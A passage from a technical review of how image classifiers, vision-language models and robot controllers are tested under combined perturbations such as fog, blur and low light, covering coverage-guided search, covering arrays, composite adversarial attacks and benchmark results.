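Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the human driver's angle for image $i$, $\theta_{ti}$ is the network's angle after alteration $t$, $\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images, and $\lambda$ sets the tolerance. The rule is lenient with $\lambda = 5$, because Chauffeur's mean squared error was 0.06 with angles scaled so that 1 means 25 degrees. Its angle could therefore differ from the driver's by almost 14 degrees without counting as an error. Since the rule compares the network's angle with the driver's and not with the network's own angle for the original photograph, an altered image can also count as an error even if the network was just as wrong before the alteration.

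At that tolerance, the team counted 6,339 errors:

| Alteration | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven alterations, one at a time | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Stacks from the search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |

Fog on Rambo accounts for almost two thirds of the total. The team checked the errors by eye and judged 130 to be false alarms, 46 of them among the stacks.

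We can't conclude from these counts that stacks are more harmful than single alterations. A strong rotation can change the correct steering angle, so Tian and colleagues left out single alterations at settings that changed the network's average error by more than a small margin. They could not apply this filter to the stacks. The 330 errors on single alterations therefore exclude the most damaging settings, while the 820 on stacks may include cases where the stack changed the correct steering angle. The comparison with rain is fairer, since they did not filter rain either. Most of the errors on stacks were large, as 597 of the 820 remained when they doubled the tolerance to $\lambda = 10$, compared with only 63 of the 741 on rain.

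The team also retrained Epoch on two thirds of a set of synthetic fog and rain images and tested it on the rest. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog, from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain and from 0.10 to 0.09 on the original images. This is a useful early result about single perturbations, but the team did not retrain the model on the stacked images that the search had found. The retraining and test images came from the same recording, where neighbouring frames look nearly alike, so the improvement could be smaller on a different road.

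### Is coverage a good guide to faults?

Tian and colleagues supported their use of coverage by showing that it varied with the steering angle. The correlation was 0.78 for Epoch but only about −0.1 for Chauffeur and Rambo, and even a strong correlation with steering angle would not show that coverage is linked to steering errors. Critics soon tested that link directly. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the adversarial search that accompanied it.

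Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran the most extensive test, in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two standard attacks, which make small changes to an image's pixels until the network gives a wrong answer, and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. Using eight networks, two of which steer cars, they generated 2,095 sets of 100 images and measured whether sets with higher coverage caused more errors. Of 64 correlations, only two were strongly positive and 33 were negative. For one of the steering networks, at DeepTest's threshold of 0.2, the correlation was about −0.2 under both attacks. The attacks succeeded 65% of the time without the coverage term and 35% when it had the greatest weight. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

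These were attacks on individual pixels, so the result applies only indirectly to a search through blur, contrast and rotation. Harel-Canada and colleagues also state that they consider coverage a poor objective for generating tests, but not useless. A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), supports them. Searching for higher coverage found fewer failures than following the gradient, the direction in which a change to the image most increases the network's error.

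One response was Neural Coverage, a measure Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023. It replaces the count of active neurons with the spread of their outputs and the correlations between them, and it outperformed earlier measures in their tests. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, point out that adding images can lower the score. If a neuron's outputs on two images are +10 and −10, their variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger set tests everything the smaller one did. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring any images that lower the score, but then the result depends on the order of the images. In this example, the score is 62.5 if the ±5 pair comes first and 100 if the ±10 pair does. In experiments, the order changed the score by up to 10.42%.

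Kim and colleagues also question whether coverage should be judged by how well it finds faults. They argue that the two are different goals, because a test set made up entirely of unusual cases may find many faults while leaving most ordinary situations untested. This is a reasonable defence of coverage as a record of what remains untested, but it does not help DeepTest much, because a tester choosing which combination of perturbations to try next wants the one most likely to cause a failure. Kim and colleagues do accept that Neural Coverage could still help guide automatic test generation.

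### Covering every pair

Combinatorial testing needs no access to the network's neurons. It relies on the assumption that most faults depend on only a few factors, so a small set of tests can expose them if it includes every combination of those factors' settings. In $t$-way testing, a covering array of strength $t$ is a list of tests in which, for any $t$ factors, every combination of their settings occurs at least once.

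Take six perturbations that are each either on (1) or off (0). Testing every combination needs $2^6 = 64$ tests. They form 15 pairs, and each pair has four settings: both off, only the first on, only the second on, and both on. Six tests include all 60 of these pair settings:

| Test | Dim light | Fog | Rain | Motion blur | Noise | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
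| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For example, test 1 has neither fog nor noise, test 2 has only fog, test 4 has only noise and test 5 has both.

In the array, every perturbation is off in test 1 and on in three of the other five tests, with a different three for each perturbation. Any two groups of three tests out of five overlap, so every pair of perturbations occurs together in at least one test. Because the groups differ, each perturbation in a pair also occurs without the other. There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, so six tests are enough for up to ten perturbations. Testing every combination of ten perturbations would take 1,024 tests.

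The six tests in the array can miss failures that require three perturbations at once. The six perturbations form 20 groups of three, and seven of these groups never occur together in the array. One missing group is dim light, rain and motion blur, as on a wet night when a pedestrian's outline is both faint and smeared. A detector that handles every pair of these but fails on all three could pass all six tests. Another missing group is dim light, motion blur and noise, a combination found in ordinary night photographs. An array of strength 3 would include both groups, and 12 tests are enough for six perturbations.

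Covering arrays also don't specify the order in which to apply perturbations. Test 3, for example, includes four perturbations, which can be applied in 24 different orders. If the order of the imaging chain is the only realistic one, the tester can use it. Otherwise, the tester can run each of tests 2 to 6 twice, reversing the order of the perturbations the second time. This covers every pair in both orders and brings the total to 11 tests, but it still includes only two of the six possible orders of any three perturbations.

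A low score on a test in the array also requires follow-up tests. Dim light and fog occur together only in test 2, which adds rain, and in test 3, which adds blur and compression. If accuracy is poor in test 2, the tester has to remove the perturbations one at a time to find out which matter. Calculating an interaction also requires scores for each perturbation alone, and this array contains none. Severity levels make arrays larger. If each perturbation has six levels, including "absent", any two have 36 combinations of levels, so a pairwise array needs at least 36 tests.

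Arrays can serve as the first stage of a more targeted search. In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) used them to choose scenarios for a simulated self-driving car. Arrays suit settings with a fixed list of options, such as the model of another vehicle. For settings that vary continuously, the team used an optimiser to look for violations of a written requirement. One such requirement is that the car must correctly classify another road user within a second of that road user becoming visible to the laser sensor.

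### Searching for the worst strengths and order

In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) searched for the most harmful version of each image. Their composite attack changes hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation within set limits. Brightness can change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the image can rotate by up to 10 degrees. Hue can take any value on the colour wheel, which allows some very strange colours. All five changes can occur without an attacker, but the search uses full knowledge of the network to choose their strengths.

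The strengths come from gradient ascent. The attack starts with a random strength $\delta$ for one perturbation, calculates whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, and takes a small step in that direction:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L})\big).$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong the network is, $\alpha$ is the step size, and clipping keeps $\delta$ within its limits. After ten steps, the attack moves on to the next perturbation. With five perturbations, ten steps each and five starting points, one order takes 250 steps. A grid search over ten strengths of each perturbation would need to test 100,000 combinations.

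Order matters for these perturbations because some of them do not commute. A pixel at 0.5 that first becomes brighter by 0.2 and then has its contrast multiplied by 1.3 ends at 0.91. In the opposite order it ends at 0.85. But a gradient requires small steps, and there is no small step from "brightness first" to "contrast first". Hsiung and colleagues get around this by blending the possibilities. They use a table $Z$ in which $z_{ij}$ is the weight of perturbation $j$ in position $i$, and every row and column adds up to 1. At each position, they apply every perturbation $A_j$ separately and average the results by weight:

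$$x^{i} = \sum_{j} z_{ij}\,A_j\big(x^{i-1}\big).$$

The final blended image changes smoothly with the weights, so the attack can adjust the weights to increase the loss. It then rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to 1 again, and the Hungarian algorithm, a standard assignment method, converts the weights into one order. The attack repeats this up to five times. The order it finds may not be the worst of the 120 possible orders, because the blended image does not correspond to any single order.

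The table below shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks in per cent. The attack searches for the worst perturbation strengths in both of the last two columns, so the strengths are not random even under "random order". The GAT rows show networks that Hsiung and colleagues trained on such attacks.

| Dataset and training | Clean | Random order | Searched order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2 | 59.7 | 44.2 |
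| CIFAR-10, GAT | 82.3 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.1 | 31.2 | 20.6 |
| ImageNet, GAT | 60.0 | 43.5 | 38.9 |

Searching for the order lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by a further 15.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.6 on ImageNet. Part of this drop may come from changes in perturbation strength, because the attack sets each strength based on the effects of the earlier perturbations, so changing the order can also change the strengths. Measuring the effect of order alone would require changing the order while keeping the strengths fixed.

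Searching for the worst order can change whether the combination scores below what its separate effects predict. On ImageNet, the ordinary network scored 50.9% under the worst hue, 72.5% under saturation, 68.2% under rotation, 69.2% under brightness and 71.8% under contrast. From these scores, the multiplicative rule predicts 37.3% for all five together, the additive rule 28.2% and the log-odds rule 24.6%. The network scored 31.2% with a random order, which is below only the multiplicative prediction, and 20.6% with the searched order, which is below all three. However, the attack chose new strengths for the combination, so these differences can't be attributed to interaction alone.

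### Training on the worst combinations

Adversarial training means attacking a network during training and teaching it to give the right answer anyway. Generalized adversarial training, or GAT, does this with the composite attack:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\text{strengths, order}} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{perturbed}}),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Hsiung and colleagues also included an attack on individual pixels, and they started from a network that already had some resistance to pixel attacks because training from scratch was unstable. On ImageNet, the training took about three days on 64 graphics processors.

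The advantage of GAT grew as they added perturbations to the ImageNet test:

| Perturbations | Ordinary training | GAT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 60.0 |
| Hue | 50.9 | 51.0 |
| Hue, saturation | 45.8 | 48.2 |
| Hue, saturation, rotation | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| The same and brightness | 25.8 | 42.2 |
| The same and contrast | 21.1 | 38.9 |

Compared with ordinary training, GAT nearly doubles accuracy under all five perturbations together but lowers it by 16 points on clean images. Most of that drop comes from the network GAT started with, which scored 62.4% on clean images. GAT also did worse by 11 to 15 points under saturation, rotation, brightness or contrast alone, even though the attack used the worst strength each time. The better choice therefore depends on how often severe combinations occur where the camera is used.

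Searching for the order during training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the five-perturbation attack only slightly, from 66.0% to 66.6%, and increased training time from 16 hours to 28. Searching for the strengths seems to matter more. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, GAT scored 67.8% under the attack, while the best of three networks trained on images with random strengths and orders scored 47.5%. But all of these tests use the same kind of attack as GAT's training, so they do not establish that GAT would also do better on randomly chosen combinations.

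*CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) introduced a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy against a composite attack combining all five perturbations with a pixel attack. In the 2022 standings, GAT was first on CIFAR-10 with 21.7%, followed by two networks with 6.6% and 4.9%. It also led on ImageNet, but with only 11.7%, ahead of 3.1% and 1.3%. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of pixel attacks, the order of the top three was reversed on both datasets, so resistance to one kind of attack is evidently a poor guide to resistance to the other. The version of the GAT study presented in 2023 gives a similar ImageNet result of 11.8%.

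### Worst case and average case

Average-case testing measures the expected accuracy that Hendrycks and Dietterich defined. In a worst-case test, a network gets credit for an image only if it is right under every combination $c$ in the set $C$ that the search tries:

$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{c \in C}\mathbf{1}(f(c(x)) = y)\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose there are 100 equally common combinations, and each photograph defeats the classifier under exactly one of them. The average accuracy is 99% and the worst-case accuracy is zero. Adding more combinations to the search can only lower the worst-case score, even if they are ones that no camera will ever record.

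Search is much better than random sampling at finding rare failures. If one combination in 1,000 causes a failure, a tester needs about 3,000 random draws for a 95% chance of finding it. But random sampling also lets the tester estimate how common failures are. If 3,000 draws produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%, provided that the draws match the conditions in which the camera will work. Search results don't support such an estimate. A search that finds nothing may have missed failures, and the failure rate can't be calculated from the 820 errors that DeepTest found by searching its stacks.

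An attack that fools one component of a driving system may have no effect on the car's behaviour because, as Tuncali and colleagues note, the complete system has ways of tolerating errors. For example, a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame may find that pedestrian in the next.

The timing of failures also matters. Suppose a search finds that a detector misses 80% of pedestrians when dim light, rain and motion blur occur together, which happens in one hour of driving in 1,000. If pedestrians are equally common in all conditions, this adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the share missed overall, but those misses would all occur on a few wet nights.

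## Vision-language models and robot controllers under combined conditions

The composite attack takes hundreds of steps per image, which is practical for a classifier but requires a lot of computation for a large vision-language model or a robot carrying out a whole task. Partly for this reason, tests of these larger systems cover few combinations. *SpaceDG* has six mixtures, and Fei and colleagues tested 15 pairs on a simulated robot. Each team ran its combinations on only one off-the-shelf model, so the results may not hold for other models.

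### Six mixtures

*SpaceDG* contains 1,102 questions about rooms, such as how many objects of a certain kind are present, which of two objects is longer, or how far the camera moved between two pictures. The team turned footage of 320 real indoor scenes into 3D models, then rendered each view clean and with each of nine perturbations. With the 3D models, they could make haze thicken with distance and create motion blur by averaging 80 views along the path of a moving camera. The correct answers come from the geometry of the room, so the perturbations do not change them.

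The team wrote six recipes for the mixtures, each imitating a common way for a picture to go wrong. Each recipe combines one primary perturbation at the benchmark's usual strength with one or two milder auxiliary ones. The table gives scores in per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and treats the first perturbation in each recipe as the primary one.

| Recipe | Primary | Auxiliary | Primary alone | Mixture |
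|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night capture | Low light | Motion blur, low resolution | 36.1 | 31.5 |
| Hazy long-range view | Haze | Low resolution, motion blur | 40.4 | 36.2 |
| Wet-lens motion | Water droplets | Motion blur, low light | 44.2 | 32.5 |
| Backlit dynamics | Over-exposure | Motion blur | 45.5 | 44.7 |
| Motion and defocus | Motion blur | Defocus, low resolution | 40.1 | 39.8 |
| Compressed portrait | Defocus | JPEG compression | 38.4 | 37.4 |

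The model scored 49.1% on clean images and averaged 42.1% over the nine single perturbations and 37.0% over the six mixtures. It averaged 40.8% when the six primary perturbations in those mixtures were applied alone, so adding the auxiliary ones lowered the average by a further 3.8 points.

Nearly all of this extra loss comes from night capture, the hazy view and wet-lens motion. The other three mixtures scored at most one point below their primary perturbation. That difference could easily be chance, since a score of 40% on 1,102 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

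Wet-lens motion, which looks like the clearest case of a harmful combination, scores 11.7 points below water droplets alone, but much of that loss could come from the low light in the mixture, even in a milder form. At the usual strength, low light alone lowers the score by 13.0 points and droplets alone by 4.9. *SpaceDG* reports scores for single perturbations only at that strength, so readers cannot predict the mixture scores from their parts or calculate an interaction. The recipes also omit the order in which the perturbations are applied, which matters for night capture because it combines blur with sensor noise.

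### Comparison with no image at all

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 33.5% on the questions without any images, and slightly lower with images from the night capture and wet-lens motion conditions. Images from those two conditions did not measurably help the model, and degrading them further could hardly have lowered its score.

*VLM-RobustBench* includes a measure that makes this visible. It divides the loss under a perturbation by the visual gain, which is the difference between the clean score and the score without images:

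$$\mathrm{RCE} = \frac{\text{clean score} - \text{perturbed score}}{\text{clean score} - \text{score without the image}} \times 100\% .$$

Relative corruption error (RCE) is 100% when a model has lost everything it gained from the image. Qwen3-VL-8B's visual gain on the room questions is only 15.6 points, so its RCE is 113% for night capture, 106% for wet-lens motion, 83% for the hazy view, 75% for the compressed portrait, 60% for motion with defocus and 28% for backlit dynamics, compared with an average of 45% for single perturbations.

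*VLM-RobustBench* applies each of its 133 perturbation settings separately rather than in combination. It tests 11 models from four families on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMBench and MMMU-Pro. MMBench questions depend heavily on the image, while MMMU-Pro questions are university-level problems that need more reasoning. On MMBench, the same Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.2% with clean images and had a visual gain of 48.2 points, three times its gain on the room questions. A compound test built on MMBench could therefore measure a much larger decline than one built on the room questions. On MMMU-Pro, the model's visual gain was only 11.4 points.

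The single-perturbation results also cast doubt on recipes with "mild" auxiliary perturbations. On MMBench, glass blur at its lowest severity lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points across nine models, while a brightness change at the highest severity lowered them by 1.6. An auxiliary perturbation at a low setting can therefore do more damage than the primary one. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from operations that resample or warp the image.

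Most settings did little harm. InternVL3.5-4B, one of the more fragile models on MMBench, lost more than a tenth of its clean score in only 13 of the 133 settings. If pairs were drawn at random from the 133, about 81% would contain none of the 13, 18% would contain one and 1% would contain two. A random sample of pairs would therefore mostly show whether mild perturbations become harmful together and would include very few pairs of severe ones.

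The perturbations in the room questions are severe even before mixing. The low-light setting keeps 0.3% to 0.5% of the light, and the low-resolution setting shrinks the picture to 2–5% of its original size before enlarging it again. People scored 80.4% on clean images, but 51.7% in low light and 50.9% under motion blur. The team did not test people on the mixtures, so some questions may have no visible answer in the night-capture pictures.

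Larger models might also cope better with the mixtures. Gemini-3.1-Pro performed best on single perturbations among the 25 models in the main comparison. It scored 63.1% on clean images and averaged 56.7% under perturbation, and over-exposure and lens distortion did not lower its score. However, no proprietary model, including Gemini-3.1-Pro, was tested on the six mixtures.

A prompt that named the perturbation and its strength raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 0.8 points on average, but Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's score fell from 48.8% to 47.0% when a prompt told it to identify the perturbation and then reason step by step. Gemini recognised low light every time but haze in only 20.4% of hazy images. Its prompt also stated that each image had at most one perturbation, which would be false for any image with combined perturbations.

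### How errors build up over a task

Each movement a vision-language-action model makes changes the next image it receives, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph does not affect the next. Suppose haze makes a cup appear two centimetres to the left of its true position. The gripper moves too far left and knocks the cup over, and the next image shows a scene that may not resemble anything in the training data. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA-GAUGE* that tests on fixed images capture only the immediate reaction to a perturbation and miss these later effects.

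A small drop in reliability at each stage can greatly reduce a robot's chance of completing a long task. A robot that completes each of ten stages with a probability of 99% completes the whole task about 90% of the time. If fog lowers the probability to 95% per stage, the success rate for the whole task falls to about 60%.

Interactions grow in the same way. Suppose a robot has a 99% chance of completing a stage in clear conditions, 96% with fog and 95% with blur. The multiplicative rule predicts 92.1% with both. If the true figure is 90%, the gap is only about two points per stage, but over ten stages it lowers the success rate from the predicted 44% to 35%. Scoring whole tasks will therefore show a larger interaction than scoring individual movements, even if the model's vision is equally affected.

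This calculation assumes that the stages succeed or fail independently, which is often untrue. A shifted camera causes the same error in every image, so the robot may always fail some tasks and never fail others. The loop also gives the robot a chance to recover, because an image taken after a near miss can show that the gripper is in the wrong place.

A second camera can help too. Many simulated robots have one fixed camera and one on the wrist. Fei and colleagues replaced the fixed camera's images with black frames, and three models still completed between 43.0% and 67.3% of their tasks. With both cameras black, they completed almost none. The wrist camera also explains part of the robustness to single perturbations. When the fixed camera was moved, the controller OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time, but a version trained without the wrist camera succeeded only 16.8% of the time. A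 perturbation of one camera may therefore look harmless when tested alone, because the other camera compensates, but become harmful when something else affects the other camera as well.

### Fifteen pairs on one controller

The pairwise test used OpenVLA-OFT, a model with seven billion parameters, in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm carries out household tasks such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials under each of six perturbations and each of their 15 pairs. The success rates under single perturbations were:

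- background textures: 85.75%
- light: 82.1%
- layout, with added objects or a moved target: 71.75%
- noise: 71.5%
- position of the fixed camera: 57.3%
- starting position of the arm: 39.1%

Only light and noise correspond closely to the natural perturbations in ImageNet-C. The benchmark's "noise" category is misleadingly named, since it consists of motion blur, Gaussian blur, zoom blur, glass blur and fog. Changes to the layout or the arm's starting position keep the task's goal but require different movements. The team left out changes to the instruction because the model largely ignores it. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, the model usually fetched the original one.

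The compositionality gap tests the multiplicative rule, so the table compares the success rates (%) that the rule predicts with the measured ones. The predictions use the model's unperturbed success rate of 97.1% from the main comparison. Using this rate closely reproduces the published test statistics. The p-values are those the team reported.

| Pair | Predicted | Measured | Difference | p-value |
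|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background + camera | 50.60 | 37.70 | −12.9 | < 0.001 |
| Background + noise | 63.14 | 51.05 | −12.1 | < 0.001 |
| Light + camera | 48.45 | 39.65 | −8.8 | < 0.001 |
| Layout + noise | 52.83 | 44.55 | −8.3 | 0.002 |
| Arm position + noise | 28.79 | 22.15 | −6.6 | < 0.001 |
| Light + noise | 60.45 | 54.00 | −6.5 | 0.033 |
| Layout + camera | 42.34 | 35.95 | −6.4 | 0.006 |
| Layout + background | 63.36 | 57.00 | −6.4 | 0.043 |
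| Camera + noise | 42.19 | 36.70 | −5.5 | 0.019 |
| Background + light | 72.50 | 67.10 | −5.4 | 0.124 |
| Background + arm position | 34.53 | 29.95 | −4.6 | 0.027 |
| Layout + arm position | 28.89 | 24.40 | −4.5 | 0.013 |
| Camera + arm position | 23.07 | 19.05 | −4.0 | 0.009 |
| Layout + light | 60.67 | 57.20 | −3.5 | 0.268 |
| Light + arm position | 33.06 | 29.65 | −3.4 | 0.095 |

All 15 pairs did worse than the multiplicative prediction, by 6.6 points on average. The three pairs that missed the 0.05 significance threshold all include light. However, the team's test left out the failed trials. If the trials are independent, a test that counts them puts all 15 pairs below 0.05, and 13 remain significant after a standard correction for testing 15 pairs.

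The largest shortfalls occur when new background textures are combined with a moved camera or noise. Changing the background lowers the score by 11 points when nothing else has changed, but by about 20 points when the camera has moved or the image is blurred or foggy. This may be because the model uses familiar surfaces to locate objects when other visual cues are unreliable. The scores for single perturbations alone would probably have made the background seem the least important of the six.

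Light with noise is the pair closest to a dim and blurry photograph. Performance under this pair fell 6.5 points short of the multiplicative prediction, almost exactly the average shortfall.

### Is generalisation "non-decomposable"?

In Fei and colleagues' measurements, OpenVLA-OFT does worse under pairs of perturbations than the multiplicative rule predicts. They conclude more broadly that generalisation is "intrinsically non-decomposable", meaning that robustness to a combination does not follow from robustness to its parts. Several features of the data make this broader conclusion too strong.

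The result depends on the prediction rule. Under the additive rule, seven pairs did worse than predicted and eight did better. For example, with a moved camera and a changed arm position, the predicted success rate is slightly below zero and the measured rate is 19%. Under the log-odds rule, all 15 pairs did better than predicted.

Only two pairs, background with camera and background with noise, score clearly below the additive prediction, by 8 and 9 points. They are the best evidence that some tasks fail only under the combination, because scores would not fall this low even if each perturbation alone made entirely different tasks fail. For most other pairs, the total could come from different tasks failing under each perturbation, and the published totals do not show which tasks failed.

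For this model, the single scores also predict the combined scores quite well. Across the 15 pairs, the correlation between the multiplicative predictions and the measured success rates is 0.98. Subtracting 6.6 points from every prediction brings 13 of them within about three points of the measured rate and leaves the other two roughly six points too high.

Finally, "intrinsically" implies a claim about models in general, but the experiment tested only one. Controllers differ greatly in what makes them fail. In the benchmark's single tests, $\pi_0$, a pretrained controller, succeeded 79.4% of the time under noise but only 6.6% with a changed arm position, while UniVLA scored 25.3% and 50.3%. There is no obvious reason to expect the same pairs of perturbations to harm both. Sawada and Kasahara found a net combined effect of only a quarter of a point for one of their controllers at medium severity.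 OpenVLA-OFT is also no longer among the most robust models. On the same benchmark, *StellaVLA* (2026) reports 92.8% under noise and 74.8% with a changed arm position, compared with 76.7% and 37.2% for OpenVLA-OFT. These are single-perturbation results, so it is unknown whether the newer model has a smaller gap on pairs.

### Every perturbation at once

Some benchmarks apply all their perturbations together without testing pairs. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) has 19 perturbations of appearance, instructions and physical conditions, and a condition named All that applies every perturbation at once. Its predecessor, *The Colosseum* (2024), tested five controllers on 20 tasks with 14 kinds of perturbation. The new version has 28 tasks for robots with one or two arms, and tests ACT, a smaller model trained only on demonstrations from the benchmark, and $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action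 model with extensive earlier training.

The single conditions affected the two models very differently. Visual perturbations lowered the success rate of ACT by about 29% on average with either robot, but lowered that of $\pi_{0.5}$ by only 8% with one arm and 10% with two. By contrast, changing the wording of the instruction hardly affected ACT, probably because ACT does not use the instruction. Paraphrasing the instruction lowered the success rate of the two-arm version of $\pi_{0.5}$ by 63.6%, and replacing the instruction with random words lowered it by 91.2%.

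Morgan and colleagues describe All as the most challenging condition, but their analysis concentrates on the single perturbations. Comparing All with these would reveal little, because $\pi_{0.5}$ completed only 21.2% of the one-arm trials and 12.6% of the two-arm trials even without any perturbation. Random words in the instruction would alone reduce the two-arm rate to about 1%. A score of zero under All could therefore result entirely from the instruction, so it would not show that the perturbations make each other worse.

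It is also unclear what "all" means here, because a robot cannot receive all four language conditions at once: a paraphrase, an instruction for another task, random words and no instruction. The last three also remove the information about what the robot should do, so they change the task instead of perturbing it. Other perturbations can make a task easier. For example, a larger banana is easier to scoop up, which could offset some of the harm from poor lighting or an unfamiliar table.

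The team compared simulation with a real arm on five tasks, with 20 trials per condition. The relative effects of the perturbations differed by an average of 12.3 percentage points between simulation and the real arm. This supports using the simulator to estimate roughly how much a single perturbation matters. The hardware tests did not include the All condition, so they provide no such support for combinations.

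### Choosing combinations for the damage they do

Xiao and colleagues take a middle course between pairs and everything at once. They divide 11 perturbation factors into three categories. Visual information covers the appearance and quality of the image, spatial structure covers viewpoints and the arrangement of objects, and control execution covers the arm's starting state and errors in its movements. The factors have 33 adjustable attributes and 268 possible values in total. Trying every combination was out of the question, so the team narrowed them down in stages:

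1. They chose the two models with the best unperturbed results, $\pi_{0.5}$ and DeepThinkVLA, and 18 scenarios of varying difficulty.
2. They tested all 268 values one at a time, which made 4,824 perturbed tasks for each model, and ranked the factors by the damage they did.
3. They tested all seven ways of choosing one or more categories, using the most harmful factor from each. They kept the most harmful choice with one category, with two and with three.
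4. Within each of these choices, they started with the least harmful factor from each category and added the others one by one, from least to most harmful. They kept the most harmful combination that did not reduce both models to zero.

To measure the damage, they use the R-Score, which gives the share of a model's unperturbed performance that remains. A model that completes 40% of its tasks normally and 10% under perturbation has an R-Score of 25. Scores slightly above 100 also occur, when a perturbation happens to help. For each combination, the team converts the R-Scores of the two models into losses $D_1$ and $D_2$ between 0 and 1, and ranks the combinations by the harmonic mean

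$$\frac{2}{1/D_1 + 1/D_2} .$$

The harmonic mean is high only if both models have high losses. Losses of 0.6 and 0.6 give a harmonic mean of 0.6, while losses of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45, although the ordinary average is 0.6 in both cases.

The three surviving combinations, which the team calls "representative", represent severe conditions at best. The procedure selects combinations that cause the greatest damage short of total failure, so the scores do not estimate how robots perform under a typical mixture. It also favours problems with the arm over problems with the image. In the single tests, changing the diffuse light left the average R-Score between 91.7 and 102.7, while some starting positions of the arm lowered it to 13.6.

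The final test applied the three combinations to 270 scenarios, with 50 trials of each for 12 models. The perturbations stayed constant in about half of the trials. In the rest, perturbations with several suitable values could change at the start, one third and two thirds of the way through. Changes during a trial cover cases such as a camera slipping during a task, which a test on single images cannot represent.

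### More categories or more factors?

The average R-Score over all models and combinations was 9.3, so the models lost on average more than nine tenths of their unperturbed performance. The score was 16.5 for the combination from one category, 8.5 for two categories and 2.9 for three. Xiao and colleagues describe the loss as growing with the number of categories, but the number of factors grows as well.

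| Categories | Factors | Perturbations | Mean R-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | Action noise, starting state of the arm | 16.5 |
| Two | 4 | Action noise, object size, image shift, camera height | 8.5 |
| Three | 8 | Action noise, object size, image shift, background, occlusion, light direction, object colour, image noise | 2.9 |

Each step doubles the number of factors, so we would expect the fall from 16.5 to 2.9 if adding factors did more damage regardless of their category. The combinations also include different factors, with the arm's starting state only in the first and camera height only in the second. Separating the effect of the number of factors from that of the number of categories would require combinations with the same number of factors drawn from one, two and three categories.

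The screening results give another reason to doubt that categories are decisive. With two categories, both reference models failed completely once five factors were combined. With three categories, they did not both fail completely until all 11 factors were present. The specific factors evidently mattered more than the number of categories.

Two models also account for most of the drop from one category to two. X-VLA fell from 52.4 to 3.5 and $\pi_{0.5}$ from 43.0 to 17.7. The average for the other ten fell only from 10.3 to 8.1, and two of them improved slightly. Adding a third category lowered that average to 2.9, a larger drop than from one category to two, although only five of the ten models lost more points with the third category than with the second.

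Since the two-factor combination does not change the image, its low scores do not show how bad conditions affect machine vision. The eight-factor combination includes several visual perturbations, but also action noise, which alone reduced the two reference models' R-Score to an average of 30.4 at its most harmful setting. The team did not compare the combined scores with predictions based on the single-factor scores. We therefore cannot tell how much of the loss comes from the visual perturbations, or whether the eight factors together are worse than expected from their separate effects.

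The models' ranking changed with the combination of factors. X-VLA came first with two factors, tenth with four and eleventh with eight. $\pi_{0.5}$ led narrowly with four factors, and GR00T1.5 led with eight, with an R-Score of 7.7 against 4.9 for $\pi_{0.5}$. A model can have a high R-Score and still complete few tasks. Without perturbations, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 57.0% of the time and GR00T1.5 only 14.2%. Multiplying these rates by the R-Scores gives success rates of about 2.8% for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 1.1% for GR00T1.5 under the eight factors, so $\pi_{0.5}$ would still complete more than twice as many tasks despite its lower R-Score.

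## Evidence from real photographs and roads

Photographs taken on wet nights combine darkness, rain and blur as they occur on the road, so researchers do not have to choose how severe each effect is or the order in which to apply them. But such photographs are scarce, and the weather's effect is hard to separate from everything else that differs between two drives. Some test sets that appear to show real bad weather also contain rain or fog added by software.

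### A benchmark with night and rain

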